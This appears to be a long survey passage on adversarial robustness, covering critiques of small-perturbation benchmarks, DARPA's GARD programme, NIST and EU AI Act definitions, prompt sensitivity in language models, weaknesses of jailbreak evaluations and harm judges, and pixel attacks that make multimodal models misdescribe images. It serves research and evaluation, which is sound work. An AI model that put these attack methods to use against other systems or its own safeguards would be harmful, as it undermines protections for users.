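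Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small perturbations in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and had hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper, so this is partly his own account. The toy problem could have both advantages even if real attackers never needed to keep their changes small.

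### What real attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues asked which attackers the published defences were meant to stop. They defined an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, however large the change, and sorted attacks into five classes by which inputs the attacker may submit.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | They found no convincing one |
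| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
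| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pay-per-view example shows why visibility often doesn't matter. Someone wants to stream a boxing match to people who haven't paid for it, while an automatic filter looks for copies of the broadcast. The streamer has to keep the match watchable but has no reason to hide the changes, because the viewers also want the filter to fail and will accept a cropped picture or a large border. Pirates already use such tricks, including filming a television screen. Many of these changes are very large when measured by any of the usual norms.

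Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could defeat only with an undetectable change, and found none. Subtle changes often help an attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually try a visible one.

They also examined the examples that defence papers used as motivation. The most common was a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. An attacker who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Designers already have to plan for missing signs, since the wind blows some over. Another example was a cheque altered so that a machine would read a larger amount. A bank teller who looked at the image would notice the mismatch, so ordinary forgery might work better.

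Some attackers don't need to alter their inputs. They can submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. A defence can make this attack easier. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network misclassified 6.2% of unaltered photographs and an adversarially trained one misclassified 16.5%. An attacker who picks photographs at random therefore has an even chance of finding a mistake within about eleven tries on the first network and four on the second. This attack is no use to the streamer, who has to show one particular match, but it suits someone who doesn't care which forbidden picture gets past a filter.

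Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. They changed the background pixels by as much as they liked but left each digit and its immediate surroundings untouched. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, using no information about the network. The median number of tries before a mistake was six.

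"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) concluded that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". It recommended that researchers either study attackers with realistic goals and abilities or give a different reason for working on small changes. The criticism did not apply to older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had started from real attacks.

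### Is the toy problem still useful?

One reply is that withstanding small changes is necessary for security, but not sufficient. An attacker who can crop or re-film a video can also alter it invisibly. A filter that withstands every change that preserves the content must therefore withstand invisible changes, so a network that fails inside the ε-ball fails the harder test too.

The logic is sound if the ball contains only images with the same content, which is almost always true at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. But a higher score on the small-change test doesn't necessarily make a system safer, because the network can get worse in some other way that an attacker could exploit, as the test set attack shows.

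Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh these effects, and the paper includes his view as a separate subsection. He argued that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than how many errors there are. A single gradient step finds a mistake near almost every image on most undefended networks, and an attacker can rely on that. He proposed choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to appear. If they supply a share q of the inputs, then

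overall accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the ordinary network had 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the network trained with TRADES had 84.5% and 48.6%. The TRADES network is the better choice only if attackers supply more than about 16% of the inputs. Later defences sacrifice less clean accuracy. The network that set the RobustBench record in 2024 has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. It is better than an ordinary classifier that scores 99% and 0% once attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs. Both calculations assume that attackers stay inside the ball, an assumption his co-authors rejected.

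The other reply is that a toy problem is a good place to test methods. Gilmer and colleagues report Goodfellow's view that work on small perturbations is useful basic research, which may help with security later. So far, solutions to the toy problem have mostly not carried over. By 2018 the best defences trained directly on the benchmark's own measure, and they did not seem to protect against other kinds of attack. In later tests, training against L∞ changes helped against some other changes, such as random noise, but hardly at all against others, such as rotations.

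Researchers have learned more about testing than about defence from the ε-ball toy problem. Because its rules were exact, they could show that a defence had failed and work out why. NIST now advises developers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks, a lesson that came largely from broken ε-ball defences, and researchers have applied the same argument to language models.

The real-world attacks that NIST reports mostly support the 2018 critique. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

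Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. This sample may understate the use of more sophisticated methods, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain. In a more technical attack on a commercial product, one team trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get past the original. NIST describes this as a demonstration, not a crime.

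### Three motives behind one benchmark

Researchers used the ε-ball for different aims, and each aim needs its own score. Some wanted to stop attackers. Szegedy and colleagues had presented their 2013 discovery as a surprising fact about neural networks, without a security motive. Other researchers wanted networks that generalise better to new conditions, or whose vision is more like people's.

| Motive | What researchers want to know | A score that would measure it |
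|---|---|---|
| Security | Can a particular attacker defeat the whole system? | How often the attacker succeeds, and at what cost, using any input the situation allows |
| Generalisation | Does the network still work when conditions change? | Accuracy on kinds of change that were absent from training |
| Likeness to human perception | Does the network see what people see? | Agreement with people's labels, including on images where a small change alters what they see |

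A security score has to cover more than the classifier, because other precautions may make a system safer without changing a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A voice assistant that announces every command it receives may be safer than one with a better speech model, because the owner will hear an unexpected purchase. Apple's Face ID measures the depth of a face as well as photographing it, so a flat picture is less likely to unlock the phone.

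To measure generalisation, Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several families of changes that preserve an image's content and leaving some out of training. A researcher might train on rotated and blurred digits, then test on digits with lines drawn across them. ImageNet-C uses the same principle. The test doesn't require a search for the worst case, so a weak attack can't inflate the score. It is less useful for judging robustness to a determined attacker, who can look for a kind of change the test doesn't include.

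Scoring how closely a network's perception resembles human perception requires answers from people. People can also make mistakes on adversarial examples when they see an image only briefly, so a fair comparison has to state how long they may look. It also has to include changes that ought to alter the answer, because otherwise a network that never changes its answer would get too high a score.

Training a network for the ε-ball can raise some of these scores and lower others. For example, adversarial training made networks worse at handling heavy fog and less likely to agree with people about handwritten digits that had been altered into different digits. A gain in robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence of progress on any of the three aims unless researchers also measure that aim directly.

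### DARPA's programme against deception

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, focused on security when it invited proposals in February 2019 for a four-year programme, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*. It wrote that tests of robustness often relied on "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security", much as Gilmer and colleagues had argued seven months earlier. DARPA asked for defences against attacks on sound and video as well as still images, and for at least one test with physical objects in each of three phases.

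The programme did not cover general robustness to noise. DARPA explained in its call that an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance. It therefore wanted a worst-case measure and left average-case measures to others.

The ε-ball survived in the programme as a baseline. DARPA proposed comparing each new defence with known ones such as "the Madry defense", meaning adversarial training within a ball whose size depends on the dataset. The comparison uses four accuracies:

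- N, the accuracy without an attack or a defence;
- P, the accuracy under attack without a defence;
- B, the accuracy under attack with the baseline defence;
- M, the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The two main scores are

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over the baseline = (M − P) / (B − P)

For the CIFAR-10 networks of Yang and colleagues, N is 93.8%, P is 0%, B is 43.5% (adversarial training) and M is 48.6% (TRADES). TRADES therefore recovers 52% of the lost accuracy, which is 1.12 times as much as adversarial training recovers. DARPA's final-phase targets for images were above 95% for the first measure and above 3 for the second.

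No defence could reach the second target on this benchmark, because three times 43.5% is more than 100%. In general, a defence can score above 3 only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy, assuming no defence recovers more than all of it. For sound and video the final target was 100, which requires a baseline that recovers less than 1%. The targets therefore make sense only for attacks that ordinary adversarial training handles badly, such as those outside its ε-ball.

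DARPA tested the programme's defences only against published attacks, which the evaluation team could adapt to each scenario, and told research teams not to develop new ones. Past defences often failed only when someone designed an attack specifically for them, so good results in these tests could be too optimistic.

The programme was winding down by March 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. His example of the threat was a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus.

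The budget documents call existing defences "brittle" because their designers had concentrated on individual attacks and tested the defences poorly. Here the word describes a defence, rather than a network, that works against the attack its designers had in mind but fails against a slightly different one.

DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists what the teams produced, including a platform for repeatable tests called Armory and a set of photographs of printed patches that fool object detectors, but gives no scores against the original targets. A later programme, described in DARPA's *SABER*, is meant to build a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions. DARPA says in *SABER* that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risk on a battlefield is "largely unknown". It said this ten years or more after researchers first showed they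 could fool neural networks with small perturbations.

### Adversarial examples in standards and law

NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks so that engineers and regulators can use the same terms. Its March 2025 edition defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The definition sets no limit on the size of the modification, so it covers the cropped boxing match. Read literally, it excludes a spam image drawn from scratch, because such an image has no original to modify. The glossary has no entry for robustness.

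NIST's list of remedies is much narrower than its definition. It lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as three classes of defence that have held up against attack. Researchers developed all three mainly for small changes measured by a norm, and none would be an obvious choice against a disguise such as a wig. NIST also calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy "inherent", a stronger claim than the evidence for photographs supports.

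The European Union's AI Act treats adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity rather than robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the European Commission's published text, *Article 15*, the paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. The next paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples alongside tampering with training data. It describes them as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is almost the same as Gilmer and colleagues' definition and sets no limit on the size of the change.

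Under the EU AI Act, most of the research that computer scientists call robustness belongs under cybersecurity. If a camera misreads a sign because of an attacker's stickers, the Act treats that as a cybersecurity problem and reserves robustness for failures such as misreading a sign in fog. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the two vocabularies by separating adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data. The labels can affect what gets measured. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity in that sentence.

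These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I.

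The amending regulation also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under this rule, a high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Standards written for digital products in general may therefore partly determine how thoroughly a company has to test for adversarial examples.

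Article 15 doesn't mention a norm, an ε or a minimum score. Whoever writes the standards will have to decide which changes an attacker may make and how many failures are acceptable. A developer whose classifier scores 73.7% at 8/255 can't tell from the Act whether that score is an appropriate level or whether it measures the right thing.

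## Brittleness and robustness in language models

A score of 73.7% at 8/255 has a precise meaning for photographs, but it has no equivalent for a language model, a neural network that reads text and writes a reply. Text has no pixel values that an attacker could shift by eight steps. Researchers also can't simply compare an open-ended reply with a label, because many differently worded replies can be correct.

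### Small changes in text

Changing one letter turns "the drug is now safe for children" into "the drug is not safe for children", which reverses the meaning. By contrast, "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share only one word, but a customer service program should treat them alike. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the second pair as an example of a change that shouldn't matter.

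Language models convert words into lists of numbers, so a researcher could draw a ball around those lists. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats a language model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion to approximate how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. This may help explain why models react to small changes, but it doesn't supply a usable perturbation set, because a user can only enter real text and a small ball around one word's numbers may contain no other word.

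In practice, researchers use one of these substitutes:

| Substitute | What may change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | A limited number of letters or words | Meaning, which a single letter can reverse |
| Paraphrase | Any wording, if the meaning stays the same | An exact boundary, because someone has to judge the meaning |
| Formatting | Spacing, capitals, separators and option labels | Differences in how people phrase a request |

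Edit distance suits typing errors, and formatting changes are the least likely to change the right answer. Paraphrases come closest to what different users would write, but they take the most checking. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase test questions and discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then judged whether the paraphrase and the original asked for exactly the same information, and another model checked that each implied the other. When people reviewed about 1,250 pairs, agreement was between 92% and 98%, depending on the test.

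If only 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five paraphrases, about 23% of questions would still have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

A model can also be too stable, keeping its answer when a small change to the input should alter it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes tests of whether a model can work out what a character in a story believes. In the usual version, the character can't see inside a container and is wrong about its contents. Making the container transparent changes the right answer, because the character can now see inside, and models may then fail. The paper groups this failure with sensitivity to spacing and option labels, but the two need opposite remedies. A model that changes its answer because of punctuation should ignore more of the text, which is the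 wrong fix for one that overlooks the word "transparent".

### Prompt sensitivity

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model. Researchers speak of prompt sensitivity when differences in wording or layout that should not matter change the model's answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews the early studies, several of which found very large effects. In 2024 Sclar and colleagues changed only features such as separators, capitals and spacing, and found gaps in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from Meta, scored 9.4% with the worst prompt and 45 points higher with the best.

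Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed just one character in the prompt. Many tests show a model a few worked examples before the real question. Su and colleagues tried 30 symbols as the separator between these examples and kept everything else the same. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to science, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the separator, they could put any of these models in first place. Telling the model which separator to expect raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

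Llama-3.1-70B was no more stable than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On a test of common sense, the gap was 40 points for the 70B model and 29 points for the 8B model.

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the widest gap between its best and worst MMLU scores, from 78.6% with an @ sign as the separator to 33.0% with a question mark. But its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The gap between the best and worst scores can therefore overstate how much a model's score usually varies.

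### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Automatic scoring often requires an answer in a fixed format, or compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. It can therefore mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded unexpectedly.

One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. Where possible, it scored the answers both by the usual rules and with a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's scores under the usual rules ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The rankings of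 four open models also became much more consistent with the judge, and the average correlation between versions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test whose usual scoring program recognises equivalent expressions, scores varied little under either method, so careful rules can work as well as a judge.

This is strong evidence that some published gaps are due more to the scoring than to the models, and the same may be true of part of the gap between separators. It doesn't show that individual answers are stable. Hua and colleagues asked people to check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some of the 12 versions of the instructions and wrong with others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%.

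Average accuracy hides changes in individual answers when questions are reworded, because the gains and losses partly cancel out. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly with each of two wordings, even though ten answers changed from right to wrong and another ten from wrong to right.

Faghih and colleagues measured how rewording questions changed the results of 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. They set the models to reply deterministically to exclude random variation. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. For up to 47%, at least two wordings gave different results.

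Some of these changes are to or from no answer, because Faghih and colleagues counted declining to answer a factual question as a separate result. On one factual test, the older model GPT-3.5 changed its result for 21.8% of questions. It was right on only 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote across the wordings, so it must have switched between a wrong answer and no answer on at least 5.9% of the questions.

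### Newer models and agents

Later models still show the problem, though less consistently. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a program to write paraphrases that expose factual errors, and used it on questions that a model had first answered correctly. On three collections of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 4.5% to 9.8% wrong after a single paraphrase, and 11.9% to 25.3% wrong in the worst case across several paraphrases. Some of these errors may be due to chance, since a model can also change its answer when asked the same question again word for word.

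Rabanser and colleagues studied agents that use tools such as web browsers and databases. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions for each task in five ways. Their score is

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, with a maximum of 1

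An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones has a prompt robustness score of 0.9, the ratio of the two rates. Most of the agents coped well with simulated tool failures and changes in data formats, but their prompt robustness varied substantially. The latest models generally showed only modest improvements. Because the score compares averages, an agent could get the maximum of 1 even if it failed on different tasks after every rewording. Agents also often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another with the same instructions, so researchers need repeated runs to separate the effect of wording from this inconsistency.

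Rewording a question doesn't always make a measurable difference. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 questions from a test of decision-making with one paraphrase of each. Across four models, it found no statistically reliable change in how often the models made the choice under study. The paper cautions that other rewordings might have an effect.

Developers can train a model on several wordings of each instruction, much as adversarial training uses perturbed images. Sadrieh tried this on four models and found that a single wording was rarely the best or worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability in results for individual questions came from the interaction between wording and question, so developers can't remove most of the variability by finding one good prompt.

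Training on several wordings at once also creates conflicts. For 57% of the weights, at least two wordings pushed the weight in opposite directions, and averaging these pushes cancelled about a fifth of their total size. When training could adjust all the weights, Sadrieh's two methods for resolving the conflicts nearly halved the variability of the results, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more wordings alone raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variability.

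### When the original input no longer matters

Tests of prompt sensitivity need an original question, because its answer determines what the model should say after the prompt changes, but attacks on a model's safeguards can be judged without one. Developers train language models to refuse to produce certain output, such as instructions for building explosives. In a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Rando and colleagues point out that such output is wrong whatever the input was.

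For photographs, researchers kept changes within an ε-ball to make sure that the original label still applied. A language model's safeguard fails if any input produces harmful output, so this definition of failure needs no original input x, perturbation δ or limit ε. It depends instead on the word "harmful", which has no formal definition. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge harm, but many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A defence that filters replies in the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful replies that the judge misses. People without specialist knowledge also find it hard to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

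The input still matters in some cases. For example, a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues regard this as a trivial attack but note that no clear standard separates trivial attacks from real ones.

Rando and colleagues also argue that the problem has become harder to solve. Attackers can write anything, and those who have the weights can also retrain the model. Image researchers never allowed retraining, because anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers. Gradient-based attacks work less well on text than on images, because text changes in discrete steps and harm has no exact formula. Citing work from 2024, Rando and colleagues write that people still find stronger attacks than automatic methods do, though AI agents may since have narrowed that gap. Without a strong automatic attack, researchers have no dependable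 equivalent of AutoAttack. They also have no ball of allowed inputs for a certificate to cover, because the input has no limit.

Robustness tests of closed models are hard to reproduce because companies sometimes update the models without announcing it and may add filters that outsiders can't inspect. A test also has to measure whether a defended model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless, just as a classifier that gives every image the same label is robust but useless.

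### Is the harder problem the right one?

For scientific understanding, Rando and colleagues recommend studying smaller problems with exact rules, like the ε-ball problem for images. They also consider the view that researchers are finally working on the right problem. Gilmer and colleagues had criticised the ε-ball as a toy problem in 2018, and developers of real language models face unlimited attacks. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is valuable even when nobody can measure it precisely.

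Safeguards might also be easier to build than robust classifiers, because a safeguard only has to prevent certain outputs in every context, while a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole and never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, so it is hard to define what a safeguard must prevent or to test that it always does. Some researchers have tried to block harmful behaviour by detecting it in a model's internal activations. Similar detectors for adversarial images failed against later attacks, and studies have already found weaknesses in the detectors for language models.

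Another view is that several imperfect defences together may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues agree that layered defences have protected users, but object that secrecy and complexity keep outsiders from testing them properly. They also accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but argue that this is progress in the average case and that most models can still produce harmful output under attack. Even rare failures matter more as models become more capable.

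The paper's argument supports the claim that progress in research on attacks and defences for language models is hard to measure. This is weaker than the claim in its title, that the research "Is Not Making Any Progress", because it leaves open how much progress there has been. Progress is also harder to measure on some problems than others. For example, when someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, researchers can often check directly whether the agent carried out a forbidden action, such as sending an email.

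Drawing on their work on images, Salvatore and colleagues similarly warn that getting the desired behaviour across all possible images and texts may be even harder than solving adversarial examples.

### Small pixel changes in multimodal models

Multimodal models accept images as well as text. The usual limit on an attacker's pixel changes, an ε-ball around the original image, still applies even though the output is text.

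Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, an open model that combines a language model with CLIP's image encoder. They measured how well it captioned photographs and answered questions about them. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares them with captions written by people; higher is better. The attacks in the table had an L∞ limit of 8/255.

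| Version of LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary, then adversarial training | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| Robust image reader | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust image reader, then adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Adversarial training on its own made the ordinary model worse and gave it no robustness. The better versions used an image encoder that other researchers had trained on perturbed images with matching text from the web. As with image classifiers, a weak attack would have overstated robustness, since the ordinary model still answered 12.5% of questions correctly under a simpler attack with the same perturbation limit.

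Open-ended answers make it harder to define a successful attack. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tried to make Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, describe one picture as if it were another. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the new object as the main one, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there. They tested 469 pairs of images, with full access to the model.

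| L∞ limit | Model confirms the new object | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The model often merged the two pictures into one plausible scene. When the attack replaced a dog with a cat, for example, the model described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's photograph. A classifier that returns a single label can't give such a mixed answer. Video was easier to attack. With changes limited to 1/255, the attack completely replaced the content in 35.9% of 128 pairs. The researchers did not require their changes to survive compression or work on other models, so a practical attack would probably need larger changes.

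Changes that attackers make without access to a model can also fool it. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that attacks at 8/255 succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-4o, 37% on Google's Gemini 2.0 and 25% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5. At 16/255, the rates rose to 97%, 89% and 67%. These are older models, but *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from newer ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. Such examples show that the newer models can fail this way, but not how often.
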